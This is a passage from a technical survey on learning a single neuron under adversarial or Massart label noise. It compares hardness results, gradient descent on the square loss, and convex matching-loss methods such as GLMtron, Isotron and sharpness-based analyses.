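A more elaborate construction, based on logic circuits, shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest training error within a nearly polynomial factor. But in the realizable case, where some neuron fits every label exactly, linear programming finds suitable weights efficiently, because a positive label y requires w·x = y and a zero label requires w·x ≤ 0.

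An improper learner can avoid the difficulty. In the set cover data, it can output e whenever the coordinate for b is 1, 1 when only the coordinate for a is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule has zero error on every example and contains no information about the smallest cover. The 2018 result therefore rules out constant-factor guarantees only for learners that must return a neuron.

A cleverer construction is unlikely to extend NP-hardness to improper learners. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao studied the standard kind of reduction, which turns an instance of an NP-complete problem into a source of labelled examples and decides the instance by whether the examples are learnable. If such a reduction worked for improper learning, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level,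 which most complexity theorists consider implausible. The theorem also holds for agnostic learning.

Part of the reason is that the reduction has to generate the examples efficiently. It computes both the input and the label from the same random bits. Anyone who could recover bits that produce a given input could compute a label from them, and in the realizable case that label would be correct. Learning such examples can therefore be hard only if recovering such bits is hard, and functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert are the basis of cryptography. Deriving their existence from NP-hardness would be a major breakthrough. Applebaum and colleagues do not rule out every type of reduction, but their results explain why Diakonikolas and colleagues used SQ algorithms and random formulas instead.

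### Massart noise

The hard data above contain inputs on which the label always differs from the best neuron's output. Massart noise rules out such inputs, which might make the problem easier. Under this noise model, some neuron gives the correct label, and at each input x the observed label differs from it with probability at most η < ½, so the correct label is always the most likely one. Within that limit, the adversary may choose a different probability for each input and any wrong label.

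Massart noise is still more harmful than the zero-mean noise of a noisy teacher, because it can shift the average label at some inputs and not others. Suppose the neuron outputs 0 at two inputs. The label at the first is 1 with probability ⅓ and 0 otherwise, while the label at the second is always 0. Both inputs satisfy the Massart condition with η = ⅓, but the average label at the first is ⅓ instead of 0.

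In *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved that efficient SQ algorithms still cannot achieve constant-factor guarantees. Their theorem for the ReLU takes η = ⅓ and inputs made of 0s and 1s in d dimensions. Such an algorithm cannot reduce its loss below one over some power of log d, roughly the loss of a constant prediction on these data, even though OPT is smaller than one over any power of log d.

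In the construction by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the neuron's output depends on the sum of a secret group of bits. It gives one output if the sum lies in a central band and is divisible by a certain number, and another otherwise. The label is always correct in the first case and wrong with probability at most ⅓ in the second. The inputs with frequent errors mostly have sums far from the centre. Such inputs are rare, which keeps OPT small. They adjust the distribution so that simple statistics of the inputs are nearly the same for both labels and an SQ algorithm cannot detect the pattern.

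### Large weights and special inputs

These constructions need weighted sums w·x that can grow with the dimension. The polynomial takes moderate values inside the band but can fall far below zero outside it, and its coefficients can be as large as t^O(t). The neuron's total weight is still only polynomial in N, so a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn it, and the obstacle is computing time.

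Individual weights need not be large. In a companion theorem for halfspaces with Massart noise, every weight is +1 or −1. Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve this by replacing each input coordinate with many identical copies and dividing its integer weight among them. This leaves w·x unchanged but makes the input vector longer. Limiting only the weights is therefore not enough if the inputs can be long.

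*Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) gives a kernel method that achieves OPT + ε for every input distribution when the inputs and weights both have length at most 1. The method is improper, but Manurangsi and Reichman later found a proper learner that also runs in time polynomial in the dimension for fixed ε. The number of examples it needs depends only on ε, and it can find the best weights in time exponential in that number. Neither algorithm contradicts the hardness results, because scaling the hard examples down to length 1, with weights of length 1, shrinks the labels by a factor polynomial in N. Learning them then requires an equally small ε, which makes the running time exponential in a power of N.

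Similarly, the constant in Frei and colleagues' gradient descent guarantee for bounded inputs depends on the range of w·x, so it is not universal.

The inputs in the parity construction are also far from Gaussian. All N coordinates are determined by n signs, so the examples occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the N-dimensional space. A Gaussian has independent coordinates and spreads out in every direction, so a weighted sum of its coordinates cannot encode a high-degree polynomial in the same way. This is why the efficient constant-factor algorithms for the ReLU restrict the input distribution.

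## How close does gradient descent on the square loss get?

Gradient descent on the square loss reaches a loss within a constant multiple of OPT if the activation is strictly increasing and the inputs are bounded. Frei and colleagues proved this in 2020, along with a weaker bound of order √OPT for the ReLU. Two papers from 2022 improved the ReLU bound to a constant multiple of OPT for Gaussian and similar inputs.

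The proofs use F(w), the loss multiplied by ½, so in this section OPT means F(v), where v is the best weight vector of length at most 1. The ½ does not change constant factors. The letter L now stands for the largest slope of the activation.

### Bounding the harm from label errors

With arbitrary labels, a small gradient step moves w closer to v only if the helpful term in ∇F(w)·(w − v) outweighs the label-error term. Frei and colleagues show that it does until the loss is comparable to OPT.

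Take a single example. Let a = σ(v·x) − y be the best neuron's error on it, and let z = (w − v)·x be the gap between the two weighted sums. If the activation has slope at least γ over the relevant range, the example adds at least γz² to the helpful term and at worst −|a||z| to the label-error term, both multiplied by σ′(w·x). Young's inequality splits the product:

|a||z| ≤ a²/(2γ) + γz²/2.

The second part has size at most γz²/2 + a²/(2γ). Subtracting this from the helpful γz² shows that the example contributes at least γz²/2 − a²/(2γ), which is positive whenever |z| > |a|/γ. With γ = 0.1 and a label that is off by 0.2, the example pulls w towards v if the weighted sums differ by more than 2, whether the label is too high or too low.

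Now average over the n training examples, with hats marking sample averages. Let Ĝ(w) be half the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))², which measures how far the current neuron's outputs are from the best neuron's. As before, Ĥ(w) is the same average with each term multiplied by σ′(w·x). Since z² is at least (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²/L², the contributions add up to

∇F̂(w)·(w − v) ≥ (γ/L²)·Ĥ(w) − (L/γ)·F̂(v).

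Each step also adds η²‖∇F̂(w)‖² to the squared distance ‖w − v‖². If every input has norm at most B, a step size η of at most γ/(8L³B²) keeps this addition small. Each step then lowers the squared distance by more than η·F̂(v) as long as Ĥ(w) exceeds 6(L³/γ²)·F̂(v). Since gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the squared distance is at most 1, some iterate w_t with t < 1/(η·F̂(v)) must have Ĥ(w_t) ≤ 6(L³/γ²)·F̂(v).

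By the same argument, w stays within distance 1 of v up to that point, so its length is at most 2 and w·x stays between −2B and 2B. The number γ is the smallest slope on that interval. Ĝ is at most Ĥ/γ, so Ĝ(w_t) ≤ 6(L/γ)³·F̂(v).

### From the sample to the distribution

The vector v does not depend on the sample, so F̂(v) is an average of n independent bounded terms, and Hoeffding's inequality puts it within order 1/√n of OPT. Because the iterate w_t depends on the sample, Frei and colleagues need a bound that holds simultaneously for all weight vectors within distance 1 of v. They get it from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For bounded weights and inputs, the complexity is of order 1/√n regardless of the dimension.

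So the true average G(w_t) exceeds the sample average Ĝ(w_t) by at most order 1/√n. The inequality F(w) ≤ 2G(w) + 2·OPT then gives

F(w_t) ≤ (12L³/γ³ + 2)·OPT + O(1/√n).

Reducing the extra error to ε takes about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε steps, and neither number depends explicitly on the dimension d. The iterate that achieves this error may come before the last one, but the learner can find it by comparing the iterates on fresh examples.

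### Why bad local minima do not contradict the theorem

In the earlier leaky ReLU example, the worse of the two minima has 3.06 times the optimal loss. There L = 1 and γ = 0.1, so the theorem allows a factor of 12,002. Gradient descent could therefore end at the worse minimum without violating the theorem.

The inequality for the inner product also limits the loss of a leaky ReLU at any local minimum where the gradient is zero, however many such minima the labels create. The inner product is zero there too, so H(w) is at most (L³/γ²)·OPT. The rest of the proof then gives F(w) ≤ (2L³/γ³ + 2)·OPT, which is 2,002·OPT for γ = 0.1. For the ReLU, γ is 0, so the proof gives no bound. This is consistent with the one-dimensional ReLU example, in which the ratio between the losses at the two minima can be arbitrarily large.

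### Why hardness for arbitrary inputs does not contradict it

The factor 12L³/γ³ + 2 depends on the inputs through γ. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, but its slope falls from ¼ at 0 to roughly e^(−2B) at 2B, so the factor grows like e^(6B). The guarantee is therefore consistent with the hardness theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which rules out constant-factor guarantees for the sigmoid when the inputs are arbitrary.

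| Longest input B | Smallest slope γ | Factor | OPT must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 164 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0177 | 34,000 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last column assumes the labels lie between 0 and 1. Gradient descent starts at the zero vector, where the neuron outputs 1/2 on every input and the loss is at most 1/8, so the theorem is informative only if the factor times OPT is below 1/8. For inputs of length 5, this happens only if the labels fit a sigmoid almost perfectly.

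When the weights have length 1, the inputs in the hard examples have length polynomial in the number of coordinates N, so the factor becomes exponential in a power of N.

For the leaky ReLU, the factor is the same for all bounded inputs, but it is much larger than the best available bound. For γ = 0.1 it is 12,002, while the linear regression method from the previous section achieves 100.

### Where the ReLU loses a square root

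The proof above needs the helpful term to be at least γz² to cancel part of the label errors. A ReLU does not satisfy this. Suppose w·x = 0.1 and v·x = −3. The outputs, 0.1 and 0, nearly agree, but the weighted sums differ by z = 3.1. The helpful contribution is 0.1 × 3.1 = 0.31, while z² is 9.61. A label error of 0.2 can contribute −0.62, which outweighs the helpful 0.31. If v·x stays at −3 and w·x approaches 0, the helpful contribution approaches 0 while z² approaches 9.

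Frei and colleagues therefore bound the label-error term as a whole. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most ‖w − v‖·B·√(2F̂(v)). They then replace ‖w − v‖ by 1, its largest possible value, and obtain

∇F̂(w)·(w − v) ≥ 2Ĥ(w) − B·√(2F̂(v)).

The square root comes from this step, because the label errors enter through their root mean square instead of their mean square, as they did for a strictly increasing activation. The distance to v now shrinks only until Ĥ(w) is about 2B·√F̂(v).

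A small Ĥ says nothing about inputs on which w is inactive. To bound G, Frei and colleagues use the spread condition, with radius α and minimum density β. The result is

F(w_t) ≤ C₁·√OPT + O(n^(−1/4)),

with C₁ of order B/(α⁴β). The slower rate comes from taking the square root of a sampling error of order 1/√n. Reaching an extra error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ examples instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples instead of 10,000.

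The factor B can also depend on the dimension d. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022) point out in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* that the bound becomes a multiple of √(d·OPT) for standard Gaussian inputs, which have length about √d. With d = 100 and OPT = 0.001, √(d·OPT) is about 0.32, which is more than the zero vector's loss of about ¼ when v has length 1.

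### How to avoid the square root

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, and Awasthi and colleagues fix this by keeping the factor ‖w − v‖ instead of replacing it by 1, and by using the spread of the inputs earlier in the proof. If the inputs are spread out and w makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with v, the helpful term is at least c‖w − v‖² for some constant c > 0. The label-error term is at most a multiple of √OPT·‖w − v‖. The helpful term is therefore larger until ‖w − v‖ falls to order √OPT. At that distance, the loss is of order OPT, because it depends on the square of the distance.

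For standard Gaussian inputs and a vector v of length 1, a short calculation gives the constants. At an angle θ between w and v, c is (π − θ − sin θ)/(2π), which is 0.091 at 90 degrees and ½ at 0 degrees. The label-error term is at most √OPT·‖w − v‖, since the ReLU is active on half of the inputs. With exact gradients and small steps, the distance thus shrinks until it is at most 11·√OPT, and the loss is then at most

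‖w − v‖² + 2·OPT ≤ 123·OPT.

When OPT is small, w ends up so close to v that the angle is nearly 0 and c is nearly ½, which lowers the factor to about 6. Starting at w = 0 works because the first step moves towards v if OPT is below 1/8, and otherwise the zero vector already has loss at most 6·OPT.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every activation whose slope is at most λ everywhere and at least α for positive z. This covers the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. They assume that the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and that in every plane the density is at least some constant near the origin and falls off exponentially far away. All log-concave distributions with this mean and variance meet these conditions.

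Under these conditions, every point with zero gradient and w·v ≥ 0 has loss at most a constant times (λ/α)⁴·OPT. The constant depends on the density bounds but not on the dimension or the length of v.

Points on the other side of the origin can be much worse, even for Gaussian inputs. Let the labels be y = ReLU(v·x) + 0.1·ReLU(−v·x), where v has length 1. The neuron with weights v misses only the small second part and has loss 0.0025. The neuron with weights −0.1v fits the second part exactly but misses the first, so its loss is 0.25, a hundred times larger, yet −0.1v is a local minimum. Gradient descent turns w towards −v if w points within about 16 degrees of −v, and away from it otherwise. Replacing 0.1 by a smaller number makes the ratio of the two losses as large as desired but narrows this cone around −v.

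Diakonikolas and colleagues show that all bad stationary points lie in a cone around −v, and that gradient descent from w = 0 avoids them. Their method draws fresh examples for each step and caps very large labels. For v of bounded length, it needs about d examples, ignoring powers of log d and log(1/ε), while the best earlier method needed at least d/ε.

While w is far from v, a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. As w approaches v, the estimate must become more precise, but the random variation in the gradient shrinks at the same rate. Every step therefore needs about the same number of examples, which is why so few suffice.

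### ReLUs with a bias

Awasthi and colleagues gave the first constant-factor guarantee for agnostically learning a ReLU with a bias in polynomial time. The best neuron is x ↦ ReLU(v·x + b), where the length of v lies between two positive constants and |b| is at most another constant. A bias of very large magnitude would make the neuron almost trivial. If v has length 1, for example, the neuron is active on about 0.003% of Gaussian inputs when b = −4, and is linear on all but about 0.003% when b = 4.

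With a bias, a small angle between the weights no longer ensures that both neurons are active on many of the same inputs. Awasthi and colleagues instead track G(w), half the mean squared difference between the two neurons' outputs, building on Vardi and colleagues' method for the realizable setting. Expanding the square shows that G(0) − G(w) is at most the average product of the two outputs, which is zero if the neurons are never active together. So if G(w) stays below G(0) by some amount δ, the sets of inputs on which the neurons are active must overlap, and the helpful term is again at least c‖w − v‖², where the distance now includes the difference between the biases.

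In the proof, c is proportional to δ⁹. Vardi and colleagues could let δ shrink as the dimension grows, because in the realizable setting a small c only slows convergence. With label errors, a small c also increases the final loss, so δ has to be a constant.

For this reason, a tiny random starting vector is not good enough. Awasthi and colleagues start with zero bias, a random direction, and a random length on the same scale as v's. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to v. For Gaussian inputs and v of length 1, a direct calculation then gives the following values at the best starting length.

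| Bias b of the best neuron | G(0) | Largest δ at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| −1 | 0.038 | 0.0011 |
| −2 | 0.0029 | 0.000011 |

Even a bias of −2 reduces δ by a factor of more than 2,000, and c depends on the ninth power of δ, so the guarantee is meaningful only for moderate biases. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) later addressed biases of any size.

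From a good start, one of the iterates reaches loss O(OPT) + ε within a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. A random start is good with at least constant probability, so the learner can try a few and keep the weights that do best on fresh examples. If it does not know the length of v, it can try different powers of 2 as the scale.

Awasthi and colleagues prove this for exact gradients and, if the labels are bounded, for ordinary gradient descent that reuses a fixed sample of polynomial size. The result also holds for non-Gaussian inputs that have bounded fourth moments, do not concentrate in thin slabs and satisfy two further spread conditions.

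### Whether the square root is ever necessary

The 2022 results show that, for Gaussian, log-concave and similarly spread inputs, the √OPT for the ReLU was a weakness of Frei and colleagues' analysis, which settles the question they had left open. With exact gradients, keeping the factor ‖w − v‖ also gives O(OPT) for the bounded, spread inputs in their theorem, with a constant that depends on B, α and β.

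If the inputs are not spread out, gradient descent can end with a loss on the order of the square root of the best loss. Suppose the input is +1 with probability 1% and −1 with probability 99%, and the labels are 1 and 0.011 respectively. At w = 0, with the convention σ′(0) = 1, the rare input pulls the weight right with strength 0.01, and the common input pulls it left with strength 0.99 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0109. The weight moves left, the neuron becomes inactive on the rare input, and gradient descent settles at w = −0.011 with a loss of 0.005. The best weight, w = 1, has a loss of 0.00006, which is 83 times smaller.

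More generally, let the rare input have probability p, and let the label of the common input be just large enough to determine the direction of the first step. Gradient descent then ends with loss p/2, while OPT is about p²/2. The final loss is therefore about 0.7·√OPT, so it cannot be bounded by a constant multiple of OPT for every p. The spread condition excludes this case because it requires a minimum share of the inputs to lie on each side of the origin.

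*Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) still describes gradient methods as possibly suboptimal under mild assumptions on the inputs, citing Frei and colleagues. But Frei and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it is not evidence that gradient descent does as badly as the bound allows on spread inputs.

### Sigmoids and long weight vectors

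The theorem of Frei and colleagues compares the learner only with weight vectors of length at most 1. A sigmoid may need much longer weights, and for long weights the square loss can have bad local minima even with Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues show this with the ramp activation, which equals z between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. In one version of their example, the label depends only on the first coordinate x₁:

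- If |x₁| is above 0.02, the label is the sign of x₁.
- If |x₁| is between 0.01 and 0.02, the label is the opposite sign.
- If |x₁| is below 0.01, the label is −100x₁.

The weight vector (100, 0, …, 0) is wrong only where |x₁| is below 0.02, with a loss of about 0.02. The opposite vector (−100, 0, …, 0) is wrong almost everywhere else, with a loss of about 1.97, four times the loss of always outputting 0. It is still a local minimum, because its output has a nonzero slope only where |x₁| is below 0.01, and there it fits the labels exactly. A small change in the weights worsens this fit and changes almost nothing elsewhere.

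All such bad stationary points lie at a distance of at least order 1/OPT from the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues remove them by adding a penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with ρ proportional to OPT³. When ‖w‖ is large, the label errors can push w outwards with a force of order at most 1/‖w‖², while the penalty pulls it inwards with force ρ‖w‖. The pull is stronger once ‖w‖³ exceeds a constant multiple of 1/ρ, which happens at a length of order 1/OPT. At that length, the penalty is of order ρ/OPT² = OPT, so it worsens the error bound by at most a constant factor.

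This works only if some shorter vector also has a low enough loss. If the label is 1 when v·x is positive and 0 otherwise, the sigmoid's loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite vector minimizes it. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some vector of length at most 1/OPT still has loss O(OPT).

They also avoid dependence on the smallest slope γ, which made the earlier factor exponential in the length of the inputs. For a long weight vector w, the sigmoid has a noticeable slope only in a slab of thickness about 1/‖w‖. Gaussian and similar inputs put a predictable share of their probability in that slab. The helpful term and the label-error term both come from the slab, so both shrink as w grows, and the balance between them does not depend on ‖w‖.

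Every approximate stationary point of the penalised loss has square loss O(OPT). This holds for the inputs described above and for activations that rise at a minimum rate between −1 and 1 and level off exponentially fast, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Gradient descent from w = 0 finds such a point with about d/ε examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this number is optimal up to logarithmic factors. No earlier polynomial-time algorithm had a constant-factor guarantee for the sigmoid, even for Gaussian inputs.

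The learner needs a rough upper bound on OPT to set ρ. If it has none, it can try a series of guesses, each half the previous one, and compare the results on fresh examples.

The constant does not depend on the dimension, but it is enormous. For the sigmoid, the proof gives a factor above 10²⁸, because it is not optimized to keep the factor small. Frei and colleagues' factor for bounded inputs of length 5 is much smaller, at 2 × 10¹². But Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions have length about 32, and for bounded inputs of that length their factor is above 10⁸⁰.

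## What is gained by minimising a convex loss instead?

A convex loss has no bad local minima, whatever the labels are, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches its global minimum from any starting point. Every non-decreasing activation has such a loss, called the matching loss. Its gradient is that of the square loss without the slope factor σ′(w·x). However, the goal is a small square loss, and the weights that minimize the matching loss need not achieve it. How far their square loss is from the smallest possible depends on the activation and the inputs.

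From here on, L(w) is again the square loss without the factor ½, OPT is its smallest value, and v is the best weight vector.

### The matching loss

Auer and colleagues defined the matching loss in 1995 to remedy the local minima and flat regions they had found. On a graph of σ(z) against z, the loss is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the height of the label y, from the point where they cross to z = w·x. It is zero when the neuron's output equals the label and grows as the output moves away from the label in either direction.

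Starting the area at z = 0 instead changes the loss only by an amount that does not depend on w. It also gives a formula that works when the curve never reaches the line:

M(w) = E[ ∫₀^(w·x) (σ(z) − y) dz ].

The gradient is

∇M(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)·x].

The second derivative of M in a direction u is E[σ′(w·x)·(u·x)²], which is never negative because σ never decreases. The labels do not appear in it, so M is convex for any labels.

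For σ(z) = z, the matching loss is half the square loss, apart from a term that depends only on y. For the sigmoid, it is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(w·x)) − y·(w·x), up to a constant. Logistic regression is therefore an instance of this method. For the ReLU, the matching loss is ½·ReLU(w·x)² − y·(w·x).

In Auer and colleagues' two-example case, the summed logistic loss has a single minimum, at w ≈ 0.013. At w = −1.57, where the square loss had its bad minimum, the slope of the logistic loss is −5.5, so gradient descent moves away from that point. At w = 20, where the square loss was almost flat, the slope is about 5.

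The matching loss also helps with inactive ReLUs. If w·x is negative, the example contributes −y·x to the gradient, rather than zero as with the squared loss. In the coordinate-vector construction, where half of the weights were stuck, every negative weight now rises until the neuron becomes active.

### GLMtron and Isotron

GLMtron is gradient descent on the matching loss with step size 1, starting from w = 0. Kakade, Kalai and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (2011) and analysed it under a noisy teacher. They assume inputs of length at most 1, labels between 0 and 1, and a known activation with slope at most 1. If the teacher's weights have length at most W, some iterate has a square loss within about W/√n of the teacher's, where n is the number of examples.

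This theorem covers the ReLU without requiring the inputs to be spread out, and its bound does not depend on the activation's smallest slope. Because the slope of σ is at most 1, the inner product of the noise-free gradient with w − v is at least the mean squared difference between the two neurons' outputs.

Kalai and Sastry, in *The Isotron Algorithm* (2009), had already studied a harder problem in which the activation is unknown too. Such a model is called a single-index model. Each round of Isotron has two steps:

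1. Compute the weighted sums w·xᵢ and find the non-decreasing function u that best fits the labels as a function of these sums.
2. Add the average of (yᵢ − u(w·xᵢ))·xᵢ to the weights.

The first step is isotonic regression, which can be done by sorting the examples by w·xᵢ and averaging neighbouring labels that are in the wrong order. If the sorted labels are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the fitted values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The fit is calibrated, meaning that the labels of examples with the same fitted value average to that value.

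If the labels are exactly u(v·x) for some v of length at most 1 and a non-decreasing u with slope at most G, the mean squared errors of all rounds add up to at most G², so one of the first G²/ε rounds has error at most ε. With noisy labels, Kalai and Sastry needed fresh examples in every round. Kakade and colleagues removed this requirement by also limiting the slope of the fitted function. Their guarantee for an unknown activation is weaker than GLMtron's for a known one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an extra error of 0.01 with W = 1 takes 10,000 examples if the activation is known and, using the dimension-independent version of the bound, 100 million if it is not.

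### When the two losses disagree

At an unconstrained minimum of M, the gradient is zero, so

E[σ(w·x)·x] = E[y·x].

At the minimum of the convex loss, the neuron's outputs and the labels have the same average product with every coordinate of the input. The vector v satisfies this condition when the labels come from a noisy teacher, but it may not when the labels are arbitrary.

Minimising the matching loss can give a square loss far above the optimum, as in this small example, which was constructed for illustration and not taken from the literature. It uses the same data on which gradient descent on the square loss failed. The input is +1 with probability 1%, with label 1, and −1 with probability 99%, with label 0.011. The ReLU with w = 1 has a square loss of 0.00012, the lowest possible (OPT). But the matching loss has slope 0.0109 at w = 1, so it falls as w decreases, reaching its minimum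 at w ≈ −0.0009. The square loss there is 0.0101, or 84 times OPT.

Label errors enter the gradient of M in proportion to their size, not their square. An error of 0.011 on 99% of the inputs therefore outweighs an error of 1 on the remaining 1%, even though the smaller error adds very little to the square loss. Making the rare input rarer and adjusting the common label to match gives a final loss of order √OPT, as with gradient descent on the square loss.

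It cannot get worse than this order, as a short calculation shows. Let σ have slope at most 1, let E[(u·x)²] be at most κ for every u of length 1, and minimize M over weights of length at most W. At the minimum, ∇M(w)·(w − v) is at most zero. This inner product again splits into a helpful term and a label-error term. The helpful term is at least the mean squared gap between the neurons' outputs, and the label-error term is at least −2W√(κ·OPT). The gap is therefore at most 2W√(κ·OPT), which gives

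L(w) ≤ 4W√(κ·OPT) + 2·OPT.

The √OPT bound of Frei and colleagues for the ReLU needed the spread condition, but this one needs only a bounded second moment.

### Activations with a minimum slope

If the activation's slope always lies between α > 0 and β, a constant-factor guarantee holds for any input distribution. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) derive it in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* by comparing the matching loss with the squared loss on each example. Let r be the neuron's output minus the label. The area that defines the matching loss is roughly a triangle with height |r| and a base between |r|/β and |r|/α, so the area lies between r²/(2β) and r²/(2α).

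Write A(w) for the average area. The minimizer w of the matching loss satisfies A(w) ≤ A(v), so

L(w) ≤ 2β·A(w) ≤ 2β·A(v) ≤ (β/α)·OPT,

apart from sampling error. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side, the factor is 10, compared with 100 for linear regression on transformed labels.

In the earlier leaky ReLU example, where the square loss had two minima, the matching loss has only one, at w ≈ 0.45, where the square loss is 0.298. The worst outcome improves from 3.06 to 1.67 times OPT, but no starting point now leads to the best weights.

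The sigmoid has no minimum slope, but its slope is small only when |w·x| is large. For inputs with Gaussian-like tails, Gollakota and colleagues prove that logistic regression has a square loss of at most

C·OPT·exp(W² + W·√log(1/OPT)),

plus a small optimization error. With W = 1, the exponential factor is about 23 for OPT = 0.01 and 112 for OPT = 0.000001, so it grows more slowly than any power of 1/OPT. With W = 3 and OPT = 0.01, it is already about 5 million. Gradient descent on the square loss with a penalty avoids this dependence on W, but its guarantee requires spread-out inputs.

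A sigmoid neuron approaches a halfspace as its weight vector grows longer. For halfspaces, no convex loss can guarantee an error rate within a constant factor of OPT, the best halfspace's error rate, even when the inputs have a log-concave distribution. Gollakota and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that minimising a convex loss can give an error rate of order OPT·log(1/OPT).

### ReLUs on spread-out inputs

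A ReLU has a minimum slope of zero, so a constant factor has to come from the inputs. With standard Gaussian inputs, a direct calculation is possible because E[ReLU(w·x)·x] equals w/2. The matching loss is then exactly

M(w) = ‖w‖²/4 − w·E[y·x],

a round bowl with its minimum at w = 2·E[y·x]. If the labels were ReLU(v·x), the minimum would be at v. The distance from w to v is therefore twice the length of E[(y − ReLU(v·x))·x], which is at most 2√OPT. The mean squared gap between the outputs is at most ½‖w − v‖², or 2·OPT. The triangle inequality gives

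L(w) ≤ (1 + √2)²·OPT ≈ 5.8·OPT.

The similar calculation for gradient descent on the square loss gave 123, or about 6 when OPT is small.

In their 2020 paper on ReLU regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this argument to log-concave inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. They prove that the matching loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some constant μ > 0 in every direction, so the gradients at w and v differ by at least μ‖w − v‖. The gradient is zero at w and has length at most √OPT at v, so ‖w − v‖ is at most √OPT/μ and the square loss is O(OPT). A simple analysis would need about d⁴ examples, because the sample gradient would have to be accurate in every direction. Their proof needs only a lower bound on the sample gradient's component along the line between the current weights and the minimizer, which reduces the dependence on d to nearly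 linear.

Two earlier Gaussian examples show that minimising the matching loss can help or hurt. With labels ReLU(v·x) + 0.1·ReLU(−v·x), the square loss has a local minimum at −0.1v, where it is a hundred times its value at v. The matching loss has only one minimum, at 0.9v, where the square loss is twice its value at v. With labels |v·x|, E[y·x] is zero by symmetry, so the matching loss is minimised at the zero vector. The square loss there is 1, again twice OPT, whereas gradient descent on the square loss started at −½v reaches OPT.

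Diakonikolas and colleagues could not show that minimizing the matching loss alone gets below a constant factor. In general it cannot, because E[y·x] does not distinguish the labels |v·x| from noise independent of the inputs.

### From a constant factor to 1 + δ

The (1 + δ)·OPT algorithm from the first section uses the minimizer w of the matching loss to divide the inputs into its three regions. Since w lies within order √OPT of v, w·x and v·x usually have the same sign unless w·x is close to zero. The algorithm therefore places the boundaries at w·x = ±t, where t = c√OPT and c is of order √log(1/δ).

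Where w·x exceeds t, the best neuron nearly always equals the linear function v·x, so ordinary least squares finds a linear function that does almost as well. The neuron differs from v·x only where v·x is negative, and there (w − v)·x must exceed t. Because w − v is so short, x must then be unusually long in the plane of w and v. With tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, such inputs add at most (δ/3)·OPT to the loss. The same argument justifies outputting 0 where w·x is below −t.

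In the band between −t and t, v·x is usually of order √OPT too. A polynomial of degree k can approximate the ReLU on an interval of length R with an error of order R/k. Here R is proportional to √OPT, up to logarithms in 1/δ, so a large enough k, depending only on δ, makes the error a small fraction of √OPT. Diakonikolas and colleagues use degree 1/δ³.

Restricting the polynomial to this band is called localisation. Without it, the interval would not shrink with OPT, and cleaner data would require a higher degree. The algorithm still takes a long time to run because the fit involves all products of up to 1/δ³ coordinates. Setting the band also requires knowing OPT, but a learner can again try several guesses.

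### Sharpness

Strong convexity is more than the constant-factor argument needs. The gradient only has to point away from v, and only while w is still far from v. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, call this weaker property sharpness. Their inequality is

∇M(w)·(w − v) ≥ (μ/2)·‖w − v‖²,

for all w of length at most 2‖v‖, except those whose squared distance from v is already below a constant times OPT/μ². Within that excluded region, the square loss is O(OPT) anyway.

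They prove it under two conditions on the inputs:

- For every u of length 1, the average of (u·x)², counting only inputs with v·x ≥ γ‖v‖, is at least λ.
- The probability that |u·x| exceeds r is at most B/r^(4+ρ) for all r ≥ 1 and some ρ > 0.

The first condition requires the inputs on which the best neuron is clearly active to extend in every direction. Unlike the earlier spread conditions, it does not require the inputs to have a density. Suppose each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and v is the first coordinate vector. These inputs can project onto a plane as isolated points, so Yehudai and Shamir's condition fails. But half of the inputs have v·x = 1, and among these the average of (u·x)² is 1 for every unit vector u, so the new condition holds with γ = 1 and λ = ½.

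For a ReLU, a vector v of length 1 and labels without errors, no input contributes a negative amount to the inner product, so the proof keeps only inputs with v·x ≥ γ. If w·x is also positive, the input contributes ((w − v)·x)². If w·x is negative, the input would add nothing to the gradient of the square loss, but with the matching loss it still contributes v·x times |(w − v)·x|. This is at least a fixed fraction of ((w − v)·x)² unless w·x is very negative, which the tail condition makes rare. The inequality therefore holds even when w points directly away from v. Label errors subtract at most a constant times √OPT·‖w − v‖, which matters only when w is close to v.

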